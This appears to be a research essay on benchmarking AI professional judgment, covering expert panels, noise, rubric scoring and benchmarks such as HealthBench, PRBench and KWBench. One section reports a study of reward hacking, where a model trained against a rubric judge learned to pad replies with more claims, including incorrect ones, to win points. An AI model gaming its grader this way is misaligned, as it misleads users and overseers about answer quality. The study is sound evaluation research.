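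Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, dealt with part of the objection. They set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest. Weighting did better in 42 of 49 studies, although performance was still measured by Cooke's scores. They also compared plain forecasting errors, without holding back any questions. Averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as the weighted model's and 1.46 times as large as those from combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking experts how unsure they were, and weighting reduced the remaining error by only about another 12%.

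The same method works on panels of language models, with modest gains. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026), a weighted panel correctly answered 85.9% of the questions on a hard knowledge test with five seed questions per subject, and 87.4% with fifty.

For professional judgment, the main difficulty is finding seed questions, which test experts against known answers. There are records of how many claims settled, but not of whether a lawyer should have asked a founder what she wanted from her contract. An expert who is good at estimating how many claims settle may not be good at judging what the lawyer should have asked.

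### When professionals judge the same case

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) defines noise as unwanted variation between judgments that ought to be the same. An organisation can measure it with a noise audit, in which several of its professionals judge the same cases separately. The audit measures only how far apart the judgments are, so nobody needs to know the right answers.

Daniel Kahneman helped run an audit in which an insurance company's underwriters set premiums for the same customers. Executives generally expect differences of around 10%, he said on Hidden Brain's *Our Noisy Minds*, but the audit found 55%. With a gap that size, two quotes averaging $10,000 could be $7,250 and $12,750. In a 1981 study that Wladawsky-Berger (2021) recounts, 208 US federal judges chose sentences for the same 16 cases. The average sentence was seven years, and two randomly chosen judges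 differed by 3.5 years, according to Next Big Idea Club's *Noise*, a summary of the book.

In *Motivations for Reframing Large Language Model Benchmarking for Legal Applications*, Ranjan and Ma cite a 2023 study by Ma, Brandon Waldon and Julian Nyarko which found that even senior attorneys rarely reach the same conclusions in legal analysis. Ranjan and Ma think this variety leads to more nuanced strategies and better results for clients, and they want AI benchmarks to preserve it.

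This is consistent with the work on noise. Kahneman accepted that diversity of opinion is often desirable, according to The Conversation's *Daniel Kahneman on noise*. A client with a difficult case may benefit from hearing two strategies, even though a defendant's sentence shouldn't depend on which judge is available.

One way to tell useful disagreement from noise is to show experts the same case again some months later. If two lawyers disagreed and each repeats their earlier advice, they probably have different approaches. If both change their minds, at least some of the disagreement is noise. Professionals do contradict themselves. Collins mentions pathologists whose ratings of biopsies correlated at only 0.63 with their own earlier ratings of the same samples.

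### What to do with disagreement

Suppose ten lawyers use a nine-point scale to rate the reply that warned the founder about her house. Five give it a 9, because the warning could save her home. The other five give it a 3, because she asked a narrow question and they think the warning will scare her out of a good deal.

The simplest approach is to average the ratings, which gives 6. This cancels some of the noise and makes it easy to rank models, but the result is an opinion none of the lawyers hold. Cooke and colleagues point out a similar problem with ranges. If one expert is confident that a value is between 0 and 1 and another that it is between 10 and 11, averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, which both experts think is wrong.

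A majority vote also hides disagreement, because a two-to-one vote yields the same label as a unanimous one. For *RGDT-Bench* (2026), a legal benchmark, three senior legal professionals independently reviewed 720 model responses, and the researchers combined their labels into one per response.

Some test-makers delete questions on which experts disagree because, as *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) explains, questions with no stable best answer work badly in a benchmark that treats one label as the truth. But a test of judgment that drops every contested question loses much of what it was meant to measure.

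Researchers can instead keep the whole distribution of answers. Some medical-school tests do this by giving partial credit for an answer that only a minority of the panel chose. This preserves the split over the founder's reply, but it needs a larger panel, and a mistake that several experts share also earns credit. The scoring also ignores which expert gave which answer. If half the panel prefers caution in every case, a model could agree with the cautious lawyers on one question and the bold ones on the next, and score well without following any consistent approach.

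Keeping a separate standard for each expert would reveal this. A report might show that a model's judgments match one lawyer's 80% of the time and another's 50%. A firm could then pick the model that suits its attitude to risk. The drawback is that each expert has to judge many cases, and each standard includes all the noise in that person's judgments. Models would also no longer have a single ranking, so a company selling a model could advertise its agreement with whichever lawyer it matched most often.

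A claim that an LLM judge, a language model that scores other models' work, agrees with humans means little unless it specifies which humans. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared LLM judges with two panels that had rated the same summaries. The judges' correlation with the three experts ranged from 0.133 to 0.550, while their correlation with the five crowdworkers never rose above 0.053.

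### Who counts as an expert

Most researchers recruit panellists by job title and years of practice. Klein and MacGregor warn that rank and experience aren't always good guides to performance. Militello was surprised to find few differences between her most experienced nurses and those with one to three years in neonatal intensive care, although she suspected that two years might be enough to learn the skill. About three-quarters of the 530 experts in the studies that Cooke and colleagues reviewed failed a standard statistical test of calibration.

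Panelists' experience may matter little for some tests. Peyrony, Hutin and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students*, scored 935 French students against different panels of 20 doctors. The median score was 69.1 out of 100 against doctors still in training and 65.4 against the most experienced group. But the questions were for undergraduates, so experience could matter more in harder cases.

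Kahneman spent much of his career documenting the errors of confident experts, while Klein studied firefighters whose intuition saved lives. In a joint 2009 paper, they agreed that an expert's intuition should be trusted if two conditions are met. The environment must be regular enough for the available cues to predict what will happen, and the expert must have had enough practice and feedback to learn those cues. The expert's confidence is not a reliable guide to whether the intuition is sound. Firefighting and much of nursing meet the conditions fairly well, but picking individual stocks does not.

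By this standard, a person can be an expert on one question and not on another. A divorce lawyer soon learns whether clients accept the settlements she recommends, but she may never hear which of them ran short of money twenty years later. She would be a good judge of whether a model's advice will appeal to a client, but less reliable on whether the client should take it.

The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index can be used to check experts when there are no correct answers. It is based on the assumption that an expert should give different ratings to cases that differ, and similar ratings to the same case on different days. To compute it, researchers show each expert a set of cases at least twice and divide the variance between cases by the variance between repeated ratings of the same case.

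Suppose two doctors rate the urgency of three patients from 1 to 9, then rate the same files again a month later. The first doctor gives 1, 6 and 7, then 3, 4 and 9. The variance between patients is 18 and the variance within them is 2, so the index, which is the first divided by the second, is 9. The second doctor gives 2, 7 and 4, then 6, 3 and 8. The variance between patients is 2 and the variance within them is 8, so the index is 0.25. The second doctor's ratings vary more for the same patient than between patients, which is a good reason to leave that doctor off the panel.

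A high index doesn't show that an expert is right. A doctor who rated urgency only by the patient's age would be perfectly consistent and separate the old from the young, but would miss every dangerously ill teenager.

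## Scoring professional work against expert rubrics

Researchers can ask experts they trust to write a rubric for each question. Rubrics give partial credit, so researchers can use them to score letters, memos and advice that have no single correct wording. A language model usually marks the replies, because lawyers and doctors would need a very long time to check thousands of them against thousands of criteria.

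### How experts write the criteria

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) describes the process in detail. PRBench is a set of law and finance questions from Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. An expert writes a question based on their own work or on clients' questions, then lists 10 to 30 criteria that a marker can judge with a yes or no. Each criterion should test one thing and include everything the marker needs to know. Together, the criteria should cover every part of a perfect response without overlapping, because a model could otherwise lose points twice for one mistake.

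Next, the expert decides how much each criterion matters, on a scale from −10 to 10. A criterion worth 8 to 10 points is essential, so a response without it fails to address the question adequately. One worth 1 to 3 points is an optional improvement. Negative criteria describe what a good response would leave out. Errors that make a response invalid, harmful or unethical get −8 to −10, while discussing an irrelevant section of the tax code might get a smaller penalty. Bar-exam graders can generally ignore that kind of irrelevant material, but a rubric can include a penalty for it.

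A second expert edits each rubric. Independent experts later reviewed the finished criteria and agreed with 93.9% of them. The listed criteria were therefore mostly sound, but the reviewers only had to judge what was on the list, so an issue that both earlier experts had forgotten would not have lowered the figure.

### Turning the marks into a percentage

To score a reply, the scorer adds up the points for every criterion the reply meets, including the negative ones, and divides by the total of the positive points:

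$$s = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

Here *w* is a criterion's weight, and *m* is 1 if the reply meets it and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a lawyer writes a rubric for the founder who asked about her indemnity clause. The decisive issue is that the clause puts her house at risk, so a warning about this is worth 10 points. Eight lesser matters, such as the deadline for notifying a claim and whether her insurance covers data leaks, are worth 2 points each, for a maximum of 26. A reply that covers all eight lesser matters but never mentions the house scores 16 points, or 62%, while one that only warns her about the house scores 10, or 38%.

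Most founders would be better off with the second reply. By PRBench's definition, a response that misses a 10-point criterion fails to address the question adequately, yet here that response scores much higher. The warning would have to be worth more than 16 points to outweigh the other eight matters together, but PRBench's scale stops at 10. Some test-makers avoid this problem with pass-or-zero criteria, where a response that misses one scores zero overall.

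Negative points help only when a reply contains something wrong. The lawyer could take 8 points off any reply that tells the founder only her company is liable. A reply that made this mistake but covered the eight lesser matters would drop to 8 of 26 points, or 31%. A reply that covered the same matters and never mentioned her house would stay at 62%.

A model's overall score is its average across all questions, and PRBench reports a negative average as zero. One model could average 62% while missing the decisive issue every time, and another could do so by giving perfect answers to 62% of the questions and useless answers to the rest. A firm would want to use these two models very differently.

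The percentage also depends on the formula. Akyürek and colleagues compare categories of criteria with a second formula, which counts up from the lowest possible score instead of from zero. The rubric's 8-point penalty makes the lowest possible score −8, so the reply worth 16 points gets 24 of 34, or 71%, instead of 62%. Scores from two benchmarks are therefore hard to compare, and there is no reason to treat 70% as a pass mark.

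### How well a model can mark

The LLM judge reads a reply and decides whether it meets each criterion. To check the judge, researchers have experts mark some of the same replies. They often measure agreement with macro-F1 because the raw agreement rate can be misleading. If experts decide that a set of replies meets 80 of 100 criteria, a judge that always answers "met" will agree with them 80% of the time.

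An F1 score combines precision and recall. For "met" verdicts, precision is the share of the judge's "met" verdicts that the experts agree with, and recall is the share of the experts' "met" verdicts that the judge also gives. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The lazy judge gets 0.89 for "met" and 0 for "not met", so its macro-F1 is only 0.44.

On 101 PRBench tasks, two experts agreed with each other at a macro-F1 of 0.813. GPT-4.1 agreed with the experts at 0.802 and o4-mini at 0.801, so these models disagreed with an expert about as often as another expert did. But the experts' agreement was well short of perfect. Their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.589.

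Experts agreed far more closely on ProfBench, a set of research and business tasks from the chipmaker NVIDIA. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.912 for 1,127 verdicts, using a version of the statistic for more than two raters. This may be partly because many of its criteria are about whether a reply states a particular fact, such as that vaccines are among the most cost-effective health investments. Reviewers also marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage.

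Judges tend to give undeserved credit in three ways. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) collected 53,447 cases in which a judge gave credit that three stronger models unanimously rejected. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the reply met only some. In 35%, the judge credited something that the reply had only implied or had left out. In 29%, the reply was on roughly the right topic but didn't make the specific point. Such a judge might, for example, credit "check who the parties are" as a warning about the founder's house.

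PRBench's rule that each criterion should test only one thing should prevent many of the errors with multi-part criteria, but its experts did not always follow it. One published finance rubric gives 10 points for stating all four steps of a response to a funding shock, and a careless judge could award all 10 to an answer that states only three.

The choice of judge also matters. Mahmoud and colleagues compared judges' verdicts with the majority verdict of three stronger models. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the majority on 82.9% of medical criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1%. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public version of OpenAI's medical test, uses GPT-4o-mini as its judge by default. Anyone comparing two scores on the same benchmark should check that the same judge produced both.

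Criteria about judgment are probably the hardest to mark. *ExecRubrics* (2026) points out that the criteria "does not overstate certainty" and "appropriately recommends urgent care" don't specify what a reply must do to meet them. To decide whether a recommendation was appropriate, the judge needs some of the clinical judgment that the test is supposed to measure.

### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create 5,000 conversations covering 26 specialties and 49 languages. HealthBench's rubrics contain 48,562 criteria. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that some conversations were synthetic and others came from people trying to make models fail.

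Three of HealthBench's themes cover skills close to professional judgment: seeking context, responding under uncertainty and referring emergencies. A rubric might give points for asking a feverish child's age before suggesting a dose, or for telling someone with crushing chest pain to call an ambulance at once.

Doctors wrote most HealthBench criteria for a single conversation each, but 34 "consensus" criteria, including one on emergency referral, apply to many. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) put HealthBench questions to Google and graded 3,474 of the resulting AI summaries. Of the 41,180 criteria it applied, 85% were specific to one conversation and 30% described something to avoid.

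OpenAI has published scores for several of its models on the full test, a hard subset and the consensus criteria:

| Model | Full test | Hard subset | Consensus criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
| o1 | 41.8% | 7.9% | 91.5% |
| o3 | 59.8% | 31.6% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 67.2% | 46.2% | 95.7% |

Even GPT-4o met most of the criteria that at least two physicians had validated, so much of the later improvement on the full test probably came from the more specific criteria. GPT-4o's average on the hard subset, reported as zero, may also have been negative. The consensus score of 95.7% doesn't show how often the model failed to send an emergency to hospital, because it averages that criterion with all the others.

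OpenAI also released 60,896 physician grades of 29,511 replies, which other researchers can use to test a judge. Mahmoud and colleagues compared three leading models from different companies with human graders in medicine and science. The models' macro-F1 scores ranged from 0.794 to 0.813, within the range of agreement between human graders on HealthBench and PRBench.

HealthBench is now of little use for choosing between models. *InclusionMed* (InclusionMed Collaboration, 2026) tested eight models on it, from the leading GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 to much smaller systems, and the standard deviation of their scores was no more than 4 points. The collaboration dropped the test because of this narrow spread, not because the best models had reached its ceiling. The scores may be so close because some of the remaining criteria reflect one doctor's preferences, which other good doctors and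 good models would not share.

### HealthBench Professional

In 2026, OpenAI followed HealthBench with HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 conversations between clinicians and models in which the model under test writes the next reply. The conversations cover consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third came from doctors deliberately looking for weaknesses in models, and that OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5. A model that scores 50 therefore wouldn't necessarily score 50 on ordinary consultations.

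At launch, physicians' replies scored 43.7, even with unlimited time and internet access. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for medical staff. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8 and Grok 4.2 36.1. If OpenAI chose the hard cases because models struggled with them, the selection should have favoured the doctors, which makes the models' lead more striking.

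Still, the comparison covers only written replies scored against a rubric. A doctor answering a colleague may leave out things the colleague obviously knows, while a model that includes them can earn points for them. Many of the criteria probably also describe an ideal reply that few people would write in full, so scores below half are unlikely to mean that qualified physicians do less than half of what good practice requires.

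Long replies have an advantage under this kind of scoring, so HealthBench Professional adjusts for length. The InclusionMed Collaboration ran each case eight times per model and adjusted each reply's score for length. It then averaged the 4,200 adjusted scores and applied a floor and ceiling only to the final average. The adjustment reduces the advantage of padding, but it counts the words in a necessary warning the same way as those in boilerplate.

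Current models score higher than those tested at launch. In the collaboration's results, published in November 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored from 61.4 to 91.2 across five kinds of clinical work, so its overall score must be above 61. Among the ten strongest models in the collaboration's index, the median score was 69.1 for patient communication, 55.5 for clinical decision-making and 48.8 for safety and ethics. Scores on safety and ethics varied most, from 21.0 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 62.5 for GPT-6 Astra.

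The collaboration also sorted the criteria into eight categories by what they tested. Models did worst at gathering information and asking for clarification, the category closest to asking the founder what she wants from the deal. This was the weakest category for seven of the ten models. The median pass rate was 66.1% without any adjustment for length, and the best was GPT-6 Astra's 74.2%.

### PRBench and ProfBench

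PRBench has 600 finance questions and 500 legal ones, with 19,356 criteria in all. The 182 professionals who wrote them based the questions on their own work. Just under half of the legal questions are written from a layperson's point of view, and about 30% of the conversations have more than one turn.

The best overall scores in November 2025 were 0.51 in finance and 0.50 in law. On the hardest half of the questions, they were 0.39 and 0.37, with GPT-5 or GPT-5 Pro in the lead. Akyürek and colleagues defined the hard questions as the ones the tested models did worst on, so those scores were bound to be low. The models are more than a year old, and current systems may do considerably better.

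The breakdown by category is more informative. Legal criteria fall into eight groups:

- legal accuracy
- applying the law to the facts
- procedural correctness
- handling uncertainty
- practical utility
- risk and ethical disclosure
- supplemental insight
- following instructions

Handling uncertainty covers stating assumptions, asking follow-up questions and explaining how the answer would change if the facts were different. GPT-5 was best at this. Grok 4 Fast Reasoning, which came second overall, led by a large margin on risk and ethical disclosure, so a firm that cared most about warnings might have preferred it.

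The common failures were inaccurate judgments, incomplete reasoning and conclusions that the model didn't explain well enough for another professional to check. Some gaps between models were specific to one area. For example, on a group of criteria about international corporate tax law, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok 4 scored 0.16.

ProfBench is much smaller, with 80 tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Its experts spent 10 to 20 hours on each task and were not allowed to use language models. In one task, an analyst at an investment bank wants a memo on how a vaccine fund raised money on capital markets and whether other causes could do the same. The rubrics have 15 to 60 criteria each. Of the criteria, 62.9% concern reasoning, 34.1% finding the right information and 3.0% style.

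GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting scored 65.9% in 2025, the best result at the time. These tasks are closer to a real assignment than most exam questions, but they spell out what the client wants. The vaccine-fund task lists its subquestions, the background to cover and the balance between text and tables, which leaves little room to test whether a model notices an unstated goal.

### Why use a rubric

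A rubric shows why a reply lost points, which a single overall grade does not. If a model scores 62% on the founder's question, her lawyer can check the marks and see that the reply never mentioned the house. Anyone can also read a published rubric and object to it, for example by arguing that the warning should be worth more than 10 points.

The marking is also repeatable and cheap. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 as a judge three times, its agreement with the experts and its bias varied by no more than 0.2%. A full run of ProfBench with o3 cost $12.

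Rubrics also make expert disagreement easier to locate. Two lawyers who give the same memo 5 and 8 out of 10 may have noticed different problems or weighed the same problem differently. If they mark it against a rubric, they can see which criteria they disagree on.

### What rubrics miss

Davis points out that good judgment involves some relevant considerations that nobody thought of in advance, and a rubric can't list those. Suppose a model tells the founder that her customer is about to go bankrupt, so the famous name may soon be worthless to her investors. If the lawyer who wrote the rubric didn't know this, the best sentence in the reply gets no points. A model that made up a false but plausible point would often escape a penalty, because the rubric wouldn't cover that either.

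Mahmoud and colleagues tested what happens when a model learns to maximise its rubric score. They trained a small open model on medical questions, using a fairly reliable judge to award points. Three leading models then compared its replies from before and after training. These models preferred the trained model's replies on 85.8% of questions when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original model's replies on 78.4% when they were not.

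The trained model's replies were more complete, but the judges without a rubric rated them worse for accuracy, relevance, conciseness and overall quality. A likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubric weight went to including something and only 8.6% to being correct or leaving something out. Experts find it much easier to list the facts a reply should contain than to list all the ways it could mislead someone. Human-written rubrics may have less of this problem, but they still have it, since about 76% of the weight in HealthBench rewards inclusion.

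The experiment doesn't show which replies doctors would have preferred, because all the judges were language models, including those that worked without a rubric. JudgmentBench addresses that question more directly by comparing rubric scores with experts' preferences. The experiment is also limited because the trained model had spent many rounds learning to earn points, unlike an ordinary model taking the test once. But developers now use rubrics in training, so a high score could partly reflect practice at satisfying rubrics.

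Length is a related problem. As training continued, the model's replies became much longer and contained more claims, including more incorrect ones. Longer replies tended to meet more of the criteria that rewarded inclusion. On PRBench, however, the three models with the longest replies did not score highest, even though their replies were nearly twice as long as the top scorers'. In finance, Kimi K2 Thinking scored about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5 with much shorter replies.

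A judge's overall impression of a reply can also influence the marks it gives on individual criteria. Psychologists call this the halo effect. An examiner who enjoys an essay, for example, may be generous about its facts. A fluent legal memo could have the same effect on a language model, which might partly explain why the judge in the Polish procurement exam gave so much higher marks than the human committee. PRBench's judge marks each criterion separately, which should reduce the effect, although it is still given the whole reply each time.

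Judges may also favour replies from their own model family. To measure this, Wang and colleagues subtracted the experts' marks from the judge's marks for each of three models. If a judge marked one model 5 points higher than the experts did and another 2 points higher, its bias was 3 points. More reasoning generally brought judges' marks closer to the experts' but also increased this bias. With a suitable judge, the researchers kept it to 1 percentage point or less.

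HealthBench Professional uses an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4, as its judge, and OpenAI's models scored highest in four of the five kinds of clinical work in the InclusionMed results. The judge may be biased towards OpenAI's models, or those models may be better at these tasks. Repeating the marking with judges from other companies would help show whether the judge is biased.

### Who has reason to build the tests

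Companies that sell legal AI also write their own tests and rubrics. Harvey, which makes AI tools for law firms, introduced BigLaw Bench in August 2024. An LLM judge scores open-ended answers against criteria. Akyürek and colleagues list both the tasks and the rubrics as private. Harvey also has a test called LAB, and Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research tools, has CoCoBench. A vendor knows its product well and can afford expert help, but customers have to trust it to choose fair tasks and report bad results.

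In *There is no free benchmark* (*PNAS*, July 2026), Guha, Zhang and colleagues argue that no single participant in the legal market has the money, expertise and incentive to produce trustworthy public tests. Vendors have the money and expertise, but they want to sell products. They can choose tasks that suit their systems, report only averages, or test several versions and publish only the best result.

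Academic researchers found that a Thomson Reuters research tool, which the company had promoted as avoiding invented answers, produced them for 33% of the researchers' questions. The company responded that its internal testing had found an error rate of 10%. Both figures could be right if the two tests used different questions, but outsiders couldn't tell because the company had not released its test.

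Law firms know what lawyers ask these tools to do, but a firm that discovers which tool is best would lose its advantage over competitors by publishing the results. Academics have more reason to publish and often know how to run a careful test, but they lack money and access to many commercial systems and confidential client files. Universities and journals also reward creating a new benchmark more than re-running an old one each year.

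Public bodies such as bar associations could choose tasks that matter to everyone, including people who can't afford a lawyer, but most of these bodies have little technical expertise. Any group that publishes its questions also risks developers training on them, deliberately or by accident.

Guha and colleagues suggest different arrangements for different budgets. A well-funded independent body could run regular tests on private data, as the US standards agency NIST has done for facial recognition since 1994. With a smaller budget, vendors, firms, academics and regulators could form a consortium and divide the work. With very little money, funders could pay for small tests of the tools that ordinary people use for problems such as eviction or child custody, since those users are least able to check the answers.

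Their argument rests on incentives and examples, not on a survey of what each group publishes, and the public rubrics complicate it somewhat. OpenAI and Scale AI both have a commercial interest in AI, yet they released their questions and criteria publicly. However, neither company mainly sells legal software, and OpenAI's models still rank first on its own tests. Scale AI and NVIDIA have also partly addressed the training problem. Scale AI holds a private set of PRBench questions in reserve, and NVIDIA keeps half of ProfBench private.

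## Testing whether a system notices what nobody mentioned

A rubric can give points for warning the founder about her house, but those points are easy to earn if the question hints at the danger. To test issue-spotting properly, a test-writer gives a system the papers a professional would have, makes an ordinary request, and scores whether the reply raises a problem the request left out. In the founder's case, the system would get the whole contract and her question about enforceability. The instructions would not mention risks, because a system may look for them only when told to.

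Models have been able to list issues on request for some time. *Evaluating the Role of Large Language Models in Legal Practice in India* (Hemrajani, 2025) reports a test in which five models and a lawyer with one year's experience received the documents from a dispute over insects in a hotel's juice. Each had to write a one-page summary covering the issues in dispute, the evidence and the time limit for the claim. Law students rated the lawyer's summary slightly below all five models' summaries. One junior lawyer is a weak benchmark, and the complaint and the hotel's defence already set out the points of disagreement. The models still had to find the issues in the documents, but the test didn't measure whether they would look for issues without being asked.

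### KWBench

*KWBench*, short for Knowledge Work Bench, does not tell the system to look for unmentioned problems (Maloo, 2026). Most of its 223 tasks have an obvious approach that leads to the wrong analysis. Maloo, who works at the company Clio AI, based 185 of the tasks on real professional incidents and adapted the other 38 from existing benchmarks, including HealthBench and ProfBench. The tasks cover fields such as acquisitions, contract negotiation, clinical pharmacy and fraud.

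Models get a request for a piece of work, usually with files such as memos, spreadsheets and contract extracts. The only general instruction is to be thorough and specific. Every model can run code, so an arithmetic error is less likely to be mistaken for a failure to notice something.

Some of the early files revealed the answer. One contract file described certain terms as "surprisingly loose", and a fraud file listed suspicious patterns already sorted by how likely they were to be real. Maloo replaced these comments with the raw terms and transactions. He also rewrote clues that stood out because of their wording or position, such as a sentence that began with "notably" or a line on its own. He kept the facts but matched the style of the surrounding text.

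This makes the test harder to game than a bar essay, but the files average only 50 to 100 lines, so the clue is still easier to find than it would be in a real client's folder.

### The offer that expires in 48 hours

In one task, a company receives an acquisition offer with a 48-hour deadline. The terms would bar the company from negotiating with anyone else for 60 days. Models typically estimate the company's value from its expected future cash flows and compare it with the offer price.

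Suppose the offer is $40 million and the forecasts put the company's value at $35 million. A model that did the calculation correctly might recommend accepting, since the offer is above the estimate.

Maloo's expert reading starts with the buyer instead. A sensible buyer would not offer $40 million for a company it values at less, so the company is worth at least that much to this buyer and could be worth $60 million. Economists call an offer like this a signal, an action that reveals something its maker knows and others do not. The deadline leaves no time to find out what others would pay, and exclusivity would then keep them away for two months. A good adviser might therefore tell the owners to ask for more time and contact other buyers before signing.

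Maloo first predicts how models will misread a task, then writes mandatory scoring criteria, usually five, that a reply with those mistakes would fail. A typical one requires the reply to identify the offer as a signal about the buyer's valuation. Of the 1,131 mandatory criteria in the benchmark, 28% explicitly require a reply to avoid a particular mistake. Each task also has five "good-to-have" criteria for depth and five "ideal" ones for the touches an experienced practitioner would add.

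A reply that fails any mandatory criterion scores zero. Otherwise its score is

$$s = 0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i$$

where *g* is the share of good-to-have criteria it meets and *i* is the share of ideal ones. This pass-or-zero rule would fix the scoring problem with the founder's contract. If the warning about her house were the only mandatory criterion, the reply that covered eight lesser matters and missed the house would drop from 62% to zero. The reply that only gave the warning would score at least 40%.

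### What the models noticed

Maloo tested 16 models. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, passing all the mandatory criteria on 27.9% of tasks, and GPT-5.4 came second with 21.1%. The two models' average scores on the tasks they passed were similar, at 82.6% and 84.1%. Maloo concludes that leading models differ mainly in which problems they recognise, and do work of similar quality once they have recognised one.

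Passing scores are similar partly because the formula gives every passing reply 40 points to start. The top 12 models' average passing scores ranged from 71.7% to 84.1%, so they earned between 53% and 74% of the remaining 60 points. The 26 tasks that both leading models passed allow a better comparison, and on those Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 81.6% and GPT-5.4 averaged 81.9%.

Failed replies often looked good. Claude Opus 4.6 met about 60% of the good-to-have criteria on tasks where it scored zero. In one task, a company pays its developers for each bug they find, and the number of bugs has risen by 316%. Every model praised the scheme's success without pointing out that in 67% of cases the developer who found the bug had also written the faulty code, which suggests that developers were creating bugs to collect the payment.

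According to Maloo, the same models correctly explain ideas such as signalling when asked directly, so they have the knowledge but fail to apply it. This is plausible, but he gives no scores for the direct questions and did not repeat the tasks with a hint. Defining a signal is also much easier than working out what a particular offer reveals. A researcher could run each task twice, adding "consider what the other side wants" the second time. If the pass rate rose from 28% to 70%, the models' main difficulty would be noticing. If it barely moved, they would be struggling to solve the problem even with the hint.

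KWBench's published results date from April 2026 and do not include the current leading models, which may do considerably better. Newer systems have taken tests with similar aims. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* gives models long legal assignments without saying exactly what to do, and GPT 6.2 Astra leads with 41.4%, ahead of GPT 6 Astra with 36.6%. AA-Briefcase uses projects built from thousands of emails, chat messages and transcripts. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that the top model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on 3% of those tasks. Both tests also involve a lot of ordinary work, so a model can lose points without missing a hidden problem.

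### What pass-or-zero scoring does to small differences

The main drawback of a pass-or-zero rule is that it magnifies small differences. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of meeting each of five mandatory criteria, and the criteria are independent. It will meet all five about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). A model with an 80% chance on each will pass only 33% of the time, so a 10-point gap on each criterion becomes a 26-point gap in the pass rate.

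The rule also magnifies mistakes by the LLM judge. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of the criteria that replies meet, about 23% of perfect replies will score zero. KWBench uses a single judge, Gemini 3 Flash, with instructions to be fairly generous. Maloo found Claude Opus too harsh in the same role, so a different judge could change the scores a good deal.

Many tasks scored zero because the model failed a single mandatory criterion. KWBench's *Models Solve Different Tasks* reports that this happened to Claude Opus 4.6 on 55 tasks and to GPT-5.4 on 77. If the rule allowed one such failure, Claude Opus 4.6 would pass 53% of tasks and GPT-5.4 would pass 56%, which would reverse their order.

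The rule makes sense when the failed criterion is the one about the founder's house, because that miss alone makes the advice dangerous. But some mandatory criteria matter less. Maloo reserves one on each task for checking that the model has read the file, and failing it carries the same penalty as missing the hidden problem. A test could apply the rule only to the decisive issue and give partial credit for the rest.

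The two leading models also passed largely different tasks. Of the 82 tasks that at least one of them passed, both passed only 26, or 31.7%. Random failures reduce this overlap. If two identical models each passed half of a set of tasks at random, both would pass a quarter and at least one would pass three-quarters, an overlap of one-third. KWBench's site claims the opposite, that random failures would produce a high overlap, and so cites the low overlap as evidence that the scoring isn't noisy.

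The models may still have different strengths. Tasks that only Claude Opus 4.6 passed tended to involve hidden motives in raw data, while those that only GPT-5.4 passed more often involved office politics and difficult bosses. Maloo ran every model three times and kept its best run, and total scores usually varied by 1 to 3 points. But two runs with the same total can pass different tasks, so the overlap in tasks passed between runs of the same model would be a better measure of noise.

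### When the expert reading is debatable

A reply can also score zero because it disagrees with the answer key. Three language models drafted the KWBench rubrics, and Maloo chose and edited the criteria. Practitioners checked that the scenarios were realistic and that the reasoning matched how an experienced person would approach them. But no professionals took the test, so nobody knows how many would pass.

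Some of the required answers are open to dispute. In one task, a company's lawyers recommend an $80,000 compliance audit before it launches a feature that shares customer data. A competitor launched the same feature four weeks ago, and regulators have taken no action. To pass, a model must treat the competitor's experience as important evidence and recognise that lawyers have their own reasons to be cautious. A good lawyer could reply that four weeks is far too little time for a regulator to act.

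In another task, models had to write the goals in a performance plan for a difficult engineer who once sued a former employer. Maloo reads the plan as preparation for a lawsuit, so its goals must be objective and must not depend on colleagues. All 16 models scored zero. Their goals were often vague or relied on teamwork, which is a real weakness. But models also had to explain the litigation risk, so five excellent goals without that explanation would still have scored zero. An employment lawyer might also object that a plan never meant to help the engineer could look like a pretext for firing him.

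A buyer may set a 48-hour deadline because its board meets on Friday. The expert reading of the offer is a good reason to investigate, but it does not prove the company is underpriced. A panel of practitioners would show which of KWBench's readings are widely shared.

### NOHARM

NOHARM, the safety test for medical advice, uses a panel and checks for many possible omissions in each case. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (*First, do NOHARM*, 2025) based it on written questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Because these questions come from practice, they keep some of the gaps in context and distracting detail that exam-writers remove.

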